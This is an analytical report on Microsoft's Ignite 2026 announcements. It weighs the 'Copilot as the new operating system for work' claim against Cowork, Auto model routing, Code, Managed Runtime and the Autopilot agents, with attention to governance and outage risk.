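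In AI, "frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models. Microsoft (2026) describes the frontier ecosystem as one in which every organisation gains from progress at the frontier and keeps what makes it unique. A bank, for example, might use the same AI model as its competitors but keep ownership of its records, its procedures and whatever its agents learn from their work. Nadella had used a longer form of the term in June. Keating (2026), in *Microsoft Build 2026. Satya Nadella Keynote Executive Summary & Full Transcript*, summarised his argument as a call for companies to stop merely consuming a frontier model and join a "frontier intelligence ecosystem" that they own and control. Microsoft's early-access scheme, the Frontier program, is separate despite the similar name.

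Nadella gave the ecosystem three aims: keeping human ambition at the centre, leaving each organisation in charge of its own intelligence and learning, and trust. On the second aim, he promises customers "ownership" of their organisation's intelligence in Microsoft's news summary but "control" of it on the keynote page. The difference could become expensive for a company that wants to leave, because a customer can control how a supplier uses its data without owning what the supplier's system has built from that data.

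The operating-system claim belongs to the first aim. Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* that Nadella kept people at the "center of it all", despite predictions that AI would make many workers obsolete. In its summary, Microsoft argues that AI should serve humanity and that this starts with the work people are trying to do. Microsoft says this is why "we think of Microsoft Copilot as the new operating system". The reason is weak, because a calendar or a spreadsheet also starts with the work people are trying to do.

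In September Nadella had written that Microsoft was building "a new OS for work". Constantin quotes him at Ignite as calling Copilot "the new operating system for work", and the shorter slogan was on the screen behind him. Changing "a" to "the" makes the claim sound more settled. But the words "we think of" present the claim as a way of looking at Copilot, which is harder to disprove than a statement about what the software does.

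After the phrase, Microsoft's summary lists Workspaces, where people and agents share a project, then Autopilot and Code. It doesn't define the phrase. Nadella introduced Workspaces by saying that the time had come for a "true multiplayer form factor", using a word from computer games to describe software that several people use together. The audience had to decide for themselves whether he meant a place where employees begin their work or a foundation that other software would need to run.

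Nadella also spoke about company data, AI spending and trust, and conceded that people cannot simply trust technology this powerful. Althoff, Andreou, Suleyman and Lamanna also spoke, and executives from customers including Alaska Airlines, AT&T, BlackRock and Chevron appeared on stage. The Avenue Mail's *Nadella pushes 'Real Outcomes' at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) quotes Nadella's X post from that day, in which he summed up the announcements as an attempt to turn technological advances into "real outcomes and new points of leverage".

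### The functions of an operating system

Nadella did not define the term, so the ordinary definition of an operating system can serve as a test. The table lists the main functions of an operating system with the closest Microsoft product to each.

| Function | How Windows does it | Closest product for work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | Start menu and taskbar | Home, Office in Copilot |
| Running programs | Processes and background services | Cowork, Autopilot |
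| Storing and finding files | File system and search | Work IQ, with OneDrive and SharePoint |
| Connecting outside equipment | Device drivers | Connectors and plug-ins |
| Enforcing permissions | User accounts and access rights | Agent 365, with Entra, Defender and Purview |
| Sharing out resources | Dividing processor time and memory | Auto |
| Serving several users | Separate accounts on one machine | Workspaces |

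Copilot matches an operating system well when it comes to starting programs. Kelly quotes Microsoft's description of Home as a "single starting point" for Chat and Cowork, and people can now open Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the same app. Home and Office in Copilot both became generally available at Ignite. Together they satisfy the simple definition Jha gave investors in 2023, in which an operating system gets a person to an application, but only for Microsoft's own programs and those that someone has connected to Copilot. An employee starts everything else from Windows, macOS or a phone.

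Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* calls Cowork "the execution layer for Microsoft 365", which sounds like the part of an operating system that runs programs. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) says, for example, that a finance team can have Cowork take forecasts from several workbooks and write a board memo explaining the variances, and a legal team can have it check a stack of agreements against company rules. Unlike Windows, which carries out a program's instructions as written, Cowork works out its own steps and uses Excel or Word to complete them, so it is more like a person using the computer than an operating system. Autopilot is more like a Windows background service because it keeps running when nobody is watching.

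Copilot has no file system of its own. Work IQ finds relevant emails and documents stored in Exchange, OneDrive and SharePoint. At Ignite Microsoft also presented Microsoft IQ, which adds data from the company's analytics and developer platforms and more than 350 connectors to other suppliers' software. The connectors work roughly like printer and camera drivers, letting one system work with products from many manufacturers without Microsoft having to rebuild each one.

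Permissions are the strongest part of the comparison. Windows checks who is logged in before it opens a file, and a company needs the same check for an agent. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025) explains that Agent 365 gives agents many of the protections people already have. Agent 365 uses Entra to manage identities, Defender to look for attacks, and Purview to apply a company's rules about data. These tools also cover agents customers build on other suppliers' platforms. But they work alongside the Copilot app rather than within it, so the comparison fits Microsoft's whole range of business software better than it fits Copilot.

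The scarce resources in AI work are computing and the money to pay for it. Auto decides which model should handle each request and how much effort it should spend. Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, has a similar tool for developers. According to Microsoft's live coverage of Ignite (Microsoft, 2026), Foundry offers more than 11,000 models and a router that balances performance against cost. Auto mostly decides what computing to buy, whereas Windows divides a fixed amount of memory and processor time among competing programs. A customer who needs more computing for AI can usually pay for more.

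Workspaces fit the comparison to an operating system least well. They are meant to bring people and agents together, whereas an operating system lets several people use one machine mainly by keeping their files and settings apart.

Some of these products were also unfinished. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the week's announcements and found only 76 generally available, most of them for the Azure cloud business. Autopilot, Workspaces and Code required the Frontier program, an extra licence or both. Ordinary customers could therefore use Copilot to start programs and hand over tasks, but not yet for background work or shared spaces.

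### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious objection is that Copilot needs another operating system underneath it, even when people open it in a browser. Employees can still open Excel if their IT department removes Copilot, but they cannot open any program on a PC if the department removes Windows without replacing it.

The outage showed that Copilot, which Microsoft was promoting as a new operating system, also depends on Windows on Microsoft's servers. A defect in a Windows process exhausted the servers' processors and memory, which are resources an operating system is supposed to manage. Microsoft stressed that the defect affected a configuration used by Exchange Online and was not in standard Windows, but it was still an operating system failure that disrupted Copilot.

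Copilot also depends on other companies' models, but this is a weaker objection to calling it an operating system than it looks. Windows is still an operating system even though it has always run on processors from other manufacturers, such as Intel. A Microsoft guide lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as available in Cowork and in Copilot for Excel from April 2026, and OpenAI's models are still central to the service. At Ignite, Microsoft announced new models of its own but also added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 to Foundry.

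But Intel did not sell an office suite, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both want people to work in their products. A model also affects the result more than a processor does. A spreadsheet should produce the same total on either of two processors, but two models given the same request may write quite different reports. Microsoft can change the model behind Copilot, but customers may notice the difference.

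Copilot also doesn't lock in its users the way an operating system does. Most PCs run one operating system at a time, and software companies have to write for it to reach its users. But an employee can use Claude or ChatGPT alongside Copilot. Microsoft can make Copilot more convenient by connecting it to an employer's files and permissions, but employees can still use other assistants if their employer allows it.

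### Description, strategy or slogan

InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), written for software developers, comes closest to treating the phrase as a technical description. Its headline puts "Copilot as the Work OS" alongside the governance of agents, and the article pairs the claim with Microsoft's new controls over agents' identities and costs. Microsoft's product names encourage this reading, since "execution layer" and "control plane" are both computing terms. Microsoft uses "control plane", which means the part of a system that sets the rules for the rest, for Agent 365. The technical description is fair for those controls, but InfoQ uses a marketing term for Copilot, writing only that Microsoft "positioned" it as an operating system.

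Others see a business strategy. The day before the keynote, Yeung (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* that Microsoft was pushing to make Copilot the layer that ties together Windows, Microsoft 365 and its other work tools. He pointed out that customers pay for Copilot on fewer than 7% of Microsoft's roughly 450 million commercial seats. They would have a much stronger reason to buy it for the rest if it were the place where work starts, rather than one more feature they could do without. Kelly likewise thinks Microsoft wants Copilot to become the foundation for all office work, and Rubino had already described it in September as central to the company's long-term AI strategy.

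The phrase can be seen as a slogan partly because of how it was presented. It appeared on a giant screen, which led IT Pro to call it a "catchphrase" in a photo caption. Johannes Ernst (2026) complained on Mastodon of the keynote's "vacuous phraseology" and its atmosphere of a science-fiction rock concert. He was only two and a half minutes into the recording, too early to judge the argument about Copilot, but his reaction to the style was reasonable. Nadella also used such comparisons freely, telling the same audience to "think of" Agent 365's new spending reports as an ERP system, the kind of software that companies use to run their accounts and supplies.

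The strategic reading is the best of the three. It explains why Microsoft gives products with such different functions the same name, and why it introduced the name before several of them were ready. As a technical claim, the phrase would be much stronger if software companies began to build products that worked only with Copilot. Windows became indispensable because other companies wrote programs that needed it. Nadella announced a Salesforce plug-in for Copilot at Ignite, but Salesforce's customers can still use its software without Copilot.

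### One service for all the work

When the operating system on a PC fails, usually only one person has to stop work, but when a shared online service fails, it affects everyone who depends on it. On 12 November a company could lose both its email and Teams, which it might have used to tell staff that email was down. Microsoft's list of affected services also includes Defender and Intune, which IT departments use to protect and manage employees' devices, so some of the people who had to respond had lost some of their own tools.

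Companies depended on Microsoft 365 in this way long before Nadella called Copilot an operating system, but his plan would deepen that dependence. During an outage, an accountant with Excel and the right workbook on a laptop can still finish a budget by hand. If she has given the job to Cowork, which runs in Microsoft's cloud, she may have to wait. Invoices and customer replies that agents were due to send that day may also be delayed. Copilot can use several models, which would help if one model supplier had trouble, but not if the fault were in the servers that connect customers to Microsoft.

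Microsoft promises 99.9% availability for Microsoft 365, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. A customer cut off for this entire outage had about 96.7% availability. Microsoft credits customers' bills when it misses the target. After an earlier outage, Messageware warned in *microsoft 365 down a maintenance bug not an attack* that these credits cover only a fraction of what a long failure costs most businesses, and advised companies to keep a second way to send messages. Messageware sells security software for Exchange and benefits when customers worry, but following its advice costs little.

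Using several suppliers would not remove the risk. Millward noted that United Airlines and several banks, including JPMorgan Chase, had outages at around the same time, and that a network upgrade had stopped air traffic across the United States on 13 November. A second supplier also costs money and gives the IT department another set of permissions to manage. For most companies, the practical question is which jobs cannot wait a day and whether staff could do them without Copilot. The follow-up work in Microsoft's final report runs into 2027, and some of it has no date.

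## The Copilot app: Home, Office and Code

Home and Office in Copilot were ready for general use at Ignite. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) promised Code "in the coming weeks", the same words Microsoft had used in September for Code's broad availability.

Home also contained features at earlier stages of release.

| Part of the app | State on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Home, with Chat and Cowork | General availability |
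| Offer to move a request from Chat to Cowork | General availability |
| Projects | General availability |
| Today | Private preview within Frontier |
| Auto's newer functions in Cowork | Frontier program |
| Office in Copilot | General availability |
| Code | Frontier program |
| App building in Cowork | General availability |
| Copilot Managed Runtime | General availability, with the rollout just starting |

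Employees may not get a Copilot feature even after it becomes generally available. Office Watch points out that Microsoft rarely states which licence a new Copilot feature needs, and advises customers to "believe Copilot when you see it". When Microsoft released Cowork in June, companies had to switch it on themselves and could choose which employees got it, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Goes Out of Preview*.

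### One box for every request

Home opens with a single text box. Earlier in the year, Microsoft had given users a toggle between chat and Cowork, so they had to know in advance which one a job needed. Now Chat answers quick questions and writes first drafts, and Copilot offers to pass longer tasks to Cowork. In Microsoft's *Home*, a post from the day of the keynote, Annie Pearl gives the example of someone who asks Chat for a meeting recap in the morning and later delegates a larger task to Cowork. Both conversations appear in the same history.

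For work that lasts weeks, a user can set up a Project, which keeps related chats, Cowork tasks and files together. The user adds instructions and sources once. Copilot checks those first and then the rest of the user's Microsoft 365 material, so the user does not have to explain the work again in each new chat.

Today is the part of Home that runs without a request from the user. It covers mail, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks, picks out what needs the user's attention, and prepares drafts and proposals for the user to approve. If a customer has asked to move a meeting, Today might show the request with a draft reply. In September, as Millward reported, Microsoft expected to bring Today to the Copilot app, Outlook and Teams. At Ignite, the private preview covered the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft warned that the design could still change.

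The Today list could save a busy manager a lot of sorting, but its usefulness depends on what it leaves out. An inbox shows every message, however badly arranged, while people who trust a shorter list may stop looking for messages it missed. Few customers were testing Today in November, so there was little evidence of how often that happened.

### How Cowork carries out a task

Once Cowork has a task, it plans the steps and finds the relevant material through Work IQ. It runs in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's computer is off, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*. Cowork returns completed work instead of drafts or recommendations.

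CRN Asia also relays two cases from the preview. One team used Cowork to compare nearly 4,000 files across two versions of a product, which Microsoft said would otherwise have taken weeks. A sales lead asked it to review a stalled pipeline (the list of deals a company hopes to close) and got back a ranking of the deals most at risk, along with lapsed follow-ups. The file comparison is the more convincing case because the work is long and tedious, and somebody can check a sample of the results. Ranking deals takes judgement, and the sales lead would need to know the customers to tell whether the ranking was any good.

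Microsoft has added suggested tasks below the text box for customers in its Frontier program, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call. Picking one starts Cowork. Brand Kit, which was rolling out at Ignite, applies a company's colours, fonts and tone from the first draft.

Use of Cowork has spread quickly among large companies. In June, after three months of preview, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* reported that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using it. By Ignite, Microsoft put the share at nearly 80%. These percentages count a firm where one department tries Cowork the same as a firm where everyone uses it daily. Microsoft also says engagement is approaching that of Teams and Outlook, which would be impressive, but it gives no figure.

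### How Auto chooses a model

Auto picks a model for each request and sets its effort, which is how much it reasons before answering. Spataro says Auto balances quality, speed and cost. Looking up a meeting date takes little reasoning, so a more expensive model would only add delay, but checking a contract against company rules may justify a slower, more expensive one.

A request passes through Auto in this order:

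1. The user writes the request in Home, and Auto selects a model and a level of effort for it.
2. If the job needs more than an answer, Copilot shows a card recommending Cowork.
3. If the user agrees, Copilot transfers the request and the relevant parts of the chat, so the user doesn't have to explain the task again.
4. In Cowork, Auto adjusts the effort at each step. It can also split a complex job among subagents, which are agents that each handle one part at the same time, and choose a suitable model for each.
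5. Cowork combines the parts into one result.

The fourth step was available only to Frontier customers in November. Microsoft's post about Cowork seems to apply the same restriction to the offer in the second step, but Pearl explicitly calls that offer generally available.

Microsoft's example of a divided job is a competitive analysis, in which subagents research each competitor in parallel and Cowork merges their findings into one brief. This saves time, but merging the findings can introduce new errors. If one subagent uses worldwide sales for its competitor and another uses only American sales for a different competitor, the comparison can be wrong even though both figures are correct. The person who receives the brief still has to check that the findings are comparable.

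Auto sets the effort using a separate model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1. Nopanen (2026) describes its predecessor in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*. A developer supplies a situation, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and the model scores the answers. The question can ask for a yes or no, a choice among options, or an amount. Nopanen compares using a general language model for such small decisions to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail". Applications can use the scores to route requests, assess AI responses and guide an agent's work, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move*.

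An agent makes many such decisions in one task, so a specialised model could save a lot of time and money. But Auto has to estimate how much effort a request needs before the work begins. Answering "Is the third-quarter total right?" might require reconciling several workbooks, even though it looks like a quick lookup. If Auto assigns too little effort, the user may get a confident answer with no sign that a slower model would have found a mistake.

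Michelin, the tyre maker, turned off Copilot's automatic model selection by default in September. In *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, Masseboeuf (2026) explains the decision with three days of measurements, checking six earlier beliefs about Auto against records of how it had routed requests. Masseboeuf writes for Michelin's software engineers, and the article appears to concern GitHub Copilot, so its results do not show how well Auto works in the office app. A company could also use the method there, running the same tasks with Auto and with a chosen model, then comparing the results and the bills.

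Microsoft also has a financial interest in which model Auto picks. A cheaper model saves Microsoft money when the customer pays a fixed price per seat, and saves the customer money when the customer pays by usage. Auto may serve both well, but the meaning of "balancing" quality against cost depends on who saves the money.

### Choosing a model by hand

Users who don't want Auto can select a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. In September, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to Chat, Cowork, Copilot Studio and the Office programs (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing*). In the week before Ignite, Cowork gained GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. Customers therefore had the choice of suppliers that Nadella had described in June.

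They can also set the effort level. DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), which reproduces an August notice to administrators, lists three levels in Cowork: Light, Medium and High. Microsoft also offers a Fast mode for some models, intended for difficult, urgent work.

Employers can narrow all these choices. They decide which models employees may use, and Quickenden mentions separate controls for different families of models, so a company could permit OpenAI's models and block Anthropic's. Administrators also decide which plug-ins and skills Cowork may use. Some European companies had a reason to hold back on Claude until 5 November, when Microsoft announced that it was bringing the Claude models in Copilot into its EU Data Boundary, under which it keeps European customers' data in the region. Employees at two companies with the same Copilot licence may get different models and different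 results from the same request.

### Where Microsoft's own models fit

Microsoft released seven models of its own at Ignite, including models for cybersecurity, images and programming. First on the list was MAI Code 2, from Suleyman's group. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts its coding quality at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's for about 40% of the price, and at 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's for 5% of the price. A lighter version, MAI Code 2 Flash, handles smaller and more frequent jobs, such as explaining code or fixing a common bug.

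DoNews, a Chinese technology site, gives the average costs per task behind those percentages: $0.309 with MAI Code 2, $0.761 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 with Claude Opus 5.5. But the software directory TrustList notes in *MAI Code 2* that Microsoft calculated its own model's cost at a 50% promotional price. At full price, a task would cost about $0.62. That is still roughly a tenth of the cost with Opus 5.5, but about four-fifths of the cost with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the saving against OpenAI's model depends heavily on the discount.

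The quality figures are averages across four programming benchmarks. Microsoft also showed web page designs and similar work to 258 people who did not know which model had made each one, and they preferred MAI Code 2's version to a rival's 64% of the time. Microsoft has tuned the model for uses such as dashboards and charts, but not yet for scientific research or agents that work on their own for very long periods.

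Microsoft expects office workers to build dashboards in Code, so MAI Code 2 looks like a natural fit for that section of the app. At Ignite, however, Microsoft released the model in GitHub Copilot, its product for programmers. People who choose a model manually in the office app pick from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Lamanna has said that Copilot also sends some tasks to Microsoft's models. For now, Microsoft's clearest contribution is Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which helps run Cowork by helping to allocate the work, much of which is done by competitors' models.

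### Office in Copilot

Microsoft introduced Office in Copilot on 9 October and made it generally available on 17 November. Its basic functions are creating, editing and collaborating on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside the Copilot app, according to GadgetBond's *The Copilot app can now create and edit Office documents* (2026). A user can ask for a budget, open the workbook that Copilot produces, change a formula and share the file without starting Excel.

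Microsoft saves the files directly in OneDrive, where a company's existing security and compliance rules apply. They are ordinary Office files, and Quickenden writes that they stay in sync across the apps, so one person can edit a presentation in Copilot while a colleague has it open in PowerPoint. Neither has to export or email a copy, which leaves fewer versions to confuse.

It is less clear how much of each program Microsoft has put into Copilot. The company advertises "the full power of Office", and Hale (2026) used a similar phrase in October in *The new Microsoft Copilot app is getting the full Office experience*. Pearl confirms editing and joint work in the post but does not list the individual functions. The missing detail hardly matters for a memo or a simple budget, but an accountant whose workbooks rely on macros (small programs stored in the file) or on links to other data should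 test them before giving up the desktop version of Excel.

Since 2023, people had mostly used Copilot with Office through a side pane in each program, opening a document and then asking for help with it. In the new app, they start with a conversation and Copilot creates the documents from it, so one request can produce both a workbook and the slides that present it. The pane suits someone who already has a draft and wants a paragraph shortened, but the app makes more sense when the files don't exist yet or the job involves several of them.

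Microsoft is keeping both. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (2026) reports that Copilot in Word now cites its sources and that PowerPoint gained Skills, which are saved instructions people can reuse instead of retyping a request. Teams and Outlook got a redesigned Copilot pane. Anyone writing a help page for employees now has to explain two ways of doing much the same thing.

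### Code and the sandbox

In Microsoft's *Copilot Code*, Marc Wautier argues that the people closest to a problem often know what would fix it. AI models can already write the program for them, but for a team to use it, somebody still has to set up a place for it to run, put it online, share it and maintain it. Microsoft wants to take over those jobs too.

Code is built on the same technology as GitHub Copilot, with an interface for people who do not program. Users describe what they want in plain language, try the result and ask for changes. Most will be unable to judge the code, so they can only test how the application behaves. A salesperson would notice if a tracker showed the wrong total, but perhaps not if it showed confidential prices to a colleague who should not see them.

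A sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program runs without free access to everything around it, reduces some of this danger. Quickenden lists one among Code's features. In GitHub's own product, when the sandbox runs on a programmer's computer, a company or programmer can limit which files the AI's commands may read or change, which networks they may reach and which stored passwords they may use (GitHub, 2026). Administrators can make these limits compulsory. Code's sandbox may differ in detail, but it has the same purpose of containing the damage if the AI runs a bad command, and it does not check whether the AI's results, such as a sales total, are correct.

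When a user publishes an application, it runs on Copilot Managed Runtime. A runtime is the environment in which a program operates, and "managed" means that Microsoft takes care of the servers. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* describes what a published application gets:

- Colleagues sign in with their work accounts, and the company's policies govern which data and outside services the application can reach.
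- The IT department sees published applications in one list, whichever tool people built them with, and has a log for audits.
- The code stays editable. A user can work on a new version while colleagues keep using the published one, and replace it when the new version is ready.

An application can keep its records in SharePoint or in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications. Storage in Microsoft Fabric was still in preview at Ignite.

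Managed Runtime fits the operating-system comparison better than Cowork does because it runs programs, including applications from outside Microsoft. Tao Zhang, a co-founder of the agent company Manus, said that applications built with Manus would run there under the customer's existing security policies. In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026) called the runtime part of Microsoft's "latest attempt to build an OS for (vibe) work". The phrase is a play on "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI. He also asked whether customers would want to move applications they had built with a competitor such as Lovable.

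They might move them to get work accounts and central oversight, which an IT department would otherwise have to arrange for each application separately. Moving away again would be harder. The customer can store the code in its own GitHub repository, but it would have to rebuild the parts of an application that depend on Microsoft's sign-in, data connections and storage. If companies came to run hundreds of small tools this way, Copilot would start to gain some of the hold over its customers that Windows has.

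### Whether Code has arrived

Office Watch expected the general release of Code in December. Endicott (2026) reported in *Want an app that doesn't exist?* that on 7 December Microsoft was rolling out a preview to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Only Insiders who lived in the United States or Canada and paid for Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro could get the preview. It can build applications from files on the user's computer as well as from a written description.

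This is the preview for individual subscribers that Microsoft had promised for later in 2026. Microsoft's public announcements still placed the general release for businesses in the future. The three-week delay was short, and December was not over, but companies outside Frontier could not yet plan around Code.

They did have another way to build applications, in Cowork. *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio* (Cunningham, 2026) had presented the method in September, and Microsoft made it generally available at Ignite. A user can describe a tool for Cowork to build or have it turn the result of a finished task into one. The application runs on the same Managed Runtime. Microsoft may intend Code for more deliberate building and Cowork for applications that grow out of other work, but a new user could easily wonder which to open.

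### An illustration: one quarterly sales review

The following example and its figures are invented. Elena manages sales at a company with four regional teams. Her employer has switched on Cowork, allows both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and belongs to the Frontier program.

She begins in Home by asking which regions missed their targets last quarter. Auto treats this as a quick question and Chat answers it. Only the South fell short, with sales of $3.3 million against a target of $3.5 million. The answer draws on workbooks she has permission to open.

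Elena then asks for a full quarterly review, with a workbook by region, eight slides for the board and a list of customers who may not renew. Copilot recommends Cowork, and she accepts. Cowork also receives her question about the South, which shows that the review needs to explain the shortfall. One subagent adds up the regional figures, another reads the notes on important accounts and a third drafts the slides. Elena closes her laptop and goes to lunch while they work. Outside the Frontier program, she could still give Cowork the same task, but Auto wouldn't divide it among subagents.

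When she returns, the workbook and the slides are in OneDrive. She opens the workbook in the Copilot app and notices a $200,000 order that she knows belongs to the West. Cowork added up the files correctly, but they counted the order twice, because the account changed hands in August and both teams recorded the sale. Without that order, the South sold $3.1 million, so its shortfall is $400,000, twice the figure Copilot first gave her.

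Elena corrects the workbook and asks Copilot to revise the slides. A colleague is already editing the presentation in PowerPoint, and the two of them agree on the wording of the slide about the South. Elena checks every figure on that slide against the workbook herself, since the board will hold her responsible for the numbers.

The review lists 14 customers at risk. Elena asks Cowork to turn the list into a small application where each salesperson can record the next step, its date and the outcome. She could also build it in Code, which her company can use through Frontier. A shared Excel sheet would work nearly as well for 14 customers, but she expects to do this again every quarter and wants salespeople in every region to enter their updates the same way.

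Before publishing the tracker, Elena tests it with two accounts she knows well and asks a colleague from another region to sign in, to check that he cannot see the South's discounts. Once published, the tracker runs on Managed Runtime and keeps its records in SharePoint. In January the regional managers ask for a column showing the date of the last call, and she adds it to a new version while they keep using the old one. If she changes jobs, the IT department can find the tracker in its list and give it to her successor.

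## Agents that keep working: Autopilot and Workspaces

Elena's tracker would still need someone to chase the salespeople who forget to fill it in. Cowork could write the reminders, but its job ends when it hands over the finished work. Microsoft designed Autopilot for jobs without a clear end. A user gives it a goal, and it works towards that goal for days or weeks, starting tasks without waiting for a request.

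Autopilot and Cowork both run in the cloud and keep going after the user closes the laptop, but Autopilot also has its own identity, memory and workspace, as Constantin reported in September. Because its identity is separate from the user's, colleagues can address the agent and administrators can restrict it. Its memory carries the user's priorities and preferences from one project to the next. Its workspace is separate from Copilot Workspaces, which teams share.

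Autopilot can also open a web browser and fill in forms on what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer. This should help with business software that has no connector to Copilot, since the agent can use the same web pages as employees.

### Setting up an Autopilot

An administrator must first switch on usage-based billing, because the normal Copilot licence doesn't cover Autopilot. The user then selects "Create your Autopilot", chooses its appearance, names it and picks from a list of suggested goals. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), the agent next maps the user's commitments, collaborators and working habits and proposes a plan. It starts work once the user approves the plan.

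In September Microsoft had also described giving the agent a role. For instance, a project manager might make it a launch coordinator with the goal of confirming every supplier by 1 March.

Some of Microsoft's suggested goals for Autopilot are easier to check than others. If Autopilot is supposed to send a daily status email, its user will notice when one doesn't arrive. "Staying ahead of commitments" is much vaguer, and the user may not discover a missed commitment until somebody complains. Microsoft warned in its guidance for Scout, the earlier version of Autopilot, that the agent might misread broad instructions and do something the user had not intended.

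Colleagues can mention the agent in Teams or Outlook as they would a person. In Microsoft's demonstration, a team planning a product launch mentions it in a Teams thread, and it drafts a document setting out a decision and books a call for the group.

### The work Microsoft has in mind

Most of Microsoft's examples involve keeping track of other people. Herrera lists handling project updates, following decisions and deadlines, reminding colleagues of their commitments, collecting material for meetings and contacting partners. A purchasing manager could have Autopilot monitor an order and alert them when a supplier needs an answer by a certain date. Autopilot would list the possible responses and leave the choice to the manager.

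Autopilot handles longer routines, such as expense claims. It finds the receipts in the user's inbox, builds the expense report and opens the company's expenses website on the Remote Computer. It enters each item there and checks with the user before submitting the claim.

These jobs suit an agent fairly well because they are rarely difficult and usually go wrong when someone forgets or gets busy. But a reminder that saves the sender time also takes up some of the recipient's. If everyone in a department of 30 has an agent sending reminders to everyone else, people could easily end up with more messages than before.

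### From OpenClaw to Scout to Autopilot

Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, according to a GeekWire report that Constantin cites. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run continuously, remember context and use tools on its owner's behalf. Users can host it themselves and connect it to different AI models.

The name Autopilot is older than the September launch. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was using it internally for a new agent feature in the planned super app. On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced "Autopilots" as a category of always-on agents, with Scout as the first. Scout came with the Copilot app by default, but more Autopilots could be built, as Cloud Wars reported. Microsoft later renamed Scout "Autopilot", after the category.

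Scout was a desktop program for Windows and macOS that used OpenClaw's technology. It could edit files, run commands, control a browser, and manage email, calendars and Teams chats. Its "heartbeat" mode repeated an instruction, such as sorting the inbox, at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours. Users could set the hours when this mode was active. They could also have Scout start a task at a fixed time or when a condition was met.

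Andreou's remark that an agent's autonomy terrifies IT administrators has a practical basis. An administrator can test what a conventional program does before installing it, but an agent works out its own steps, so testing gives only a rough idea of what it will do later. If it runs on an employee's computer, it may also be able to access much of what the employee can.

In the June announcement, Microsoft described several restrictions meant to make Scout safe for companies. Each agent would have its own identity in Entra, so a company could trace its actions. The agent's credentials would cover only its current task and stay out of the logs. The agent could reach only approved resources, and the company's data rules would apply before the agent sent or wrote anything. Microsoft also promised to contribute a feature to OpenClaw that would let organisations check their installation against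 their own security requirements.

The documentation for the preview described less protection than an administrator would have expected from the announcement. In its FAQ on responsible use, Microsoft explained that Scout signed in with the employee's existing credentials and had the same permissions as the employee, which is hard to reconcile with a separate identity for each agent. Scout also sent its requests to AI models through GitHub Copilot, where some of Microsoft 365's protections did not apply, including its commitments on data location and retention. Documents that Scout produced might not inherit the confidentiality labels of their sources. This was prerelease documentation, and Microsoft could change it.

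The November version differs from Scout in several ways that matter to an IT department.

| | Scout preview | Autopilot at Ignite |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's Windows or Mac computer | Microsoft's cloud, plus managed devices if administrators allow them |
| Sign-in and identity | The user's own credentials, according to the FAQ | Its own identity in Agent 365 |
| Background work | Heartbeat mode and automations | Goals and routines |
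| Permission to act | User's choices, within administrators' limits | Administrators decide whether actions can go ahead automatically |
| Access | Frontier program, device policy and GitHub Copilot licence | Frontier program and usage-based billing |

In *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (2026), Quickenden argues that Autopilot is fundamentally different from OpenClaw because Microsoft built it around corporate identity, permissions and administration, rather than taking a highly autonomous agent and then working out how to secure it. But Microsoft did roughly that with Scout. His practical point holds up better, because a company already using Microsoft's security tools would have less to set up with Autopilot. OpenClaw's developers are working on an enterprise version with similar controls, but in November they still recommended it only for internal pilots.

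*Microsoft Build 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, had made the resemblance clear in June by calling these agents "enterprise claws". It noted that administrators had to approve them, and treated good governance as critical for agents that work unattended.

### Availability and early evidence

Microsoft scheduled Autopilot's private preview for the end of September. On 17 November, Spataro announced that it was "beginning to roll out to Frontier customers today". Since the rollout was only beginning, some companies in the program may have had to wait. Frontier organisations had been able to try Scout since June, but this was their first access to the redesigned cloud version. When Microsoft announced Autopilot in September, it gave no date for general availability.

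At Ignite, Microsoft demonstrated an Autopilot called Sebastian that helped its user prepare for the day and coordinate meetings. It had written 40 replies to Teams conversations, sorted them by priority and queued them so the user could edit them. Quickenden, who described the demonstration the next day, thought the product started to get interesting at this point.

Sebastian wrote 40 replies, but that count doesn't measure how many the user could have sent unchanged or how long the user took to check them. If each took half a minute to check, all 40 would take 20 minutes. That could still be worthwhile for someone who would have spent an hour writing the replies, but less so if half the conversations didn't need an answer.

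Microsoft's employees used an early desktop version of Scout before customers did. The company reported that Scout was taking on coordination and revealing risks sooner, but gave no figures in the announcement. AJ Ansari, chief operating officer of DSWi, told Cloud Wars that Scout handles "all the stuff that quietly eats your morning", which describes the agent's purpose but doesn't measure the time it saves.

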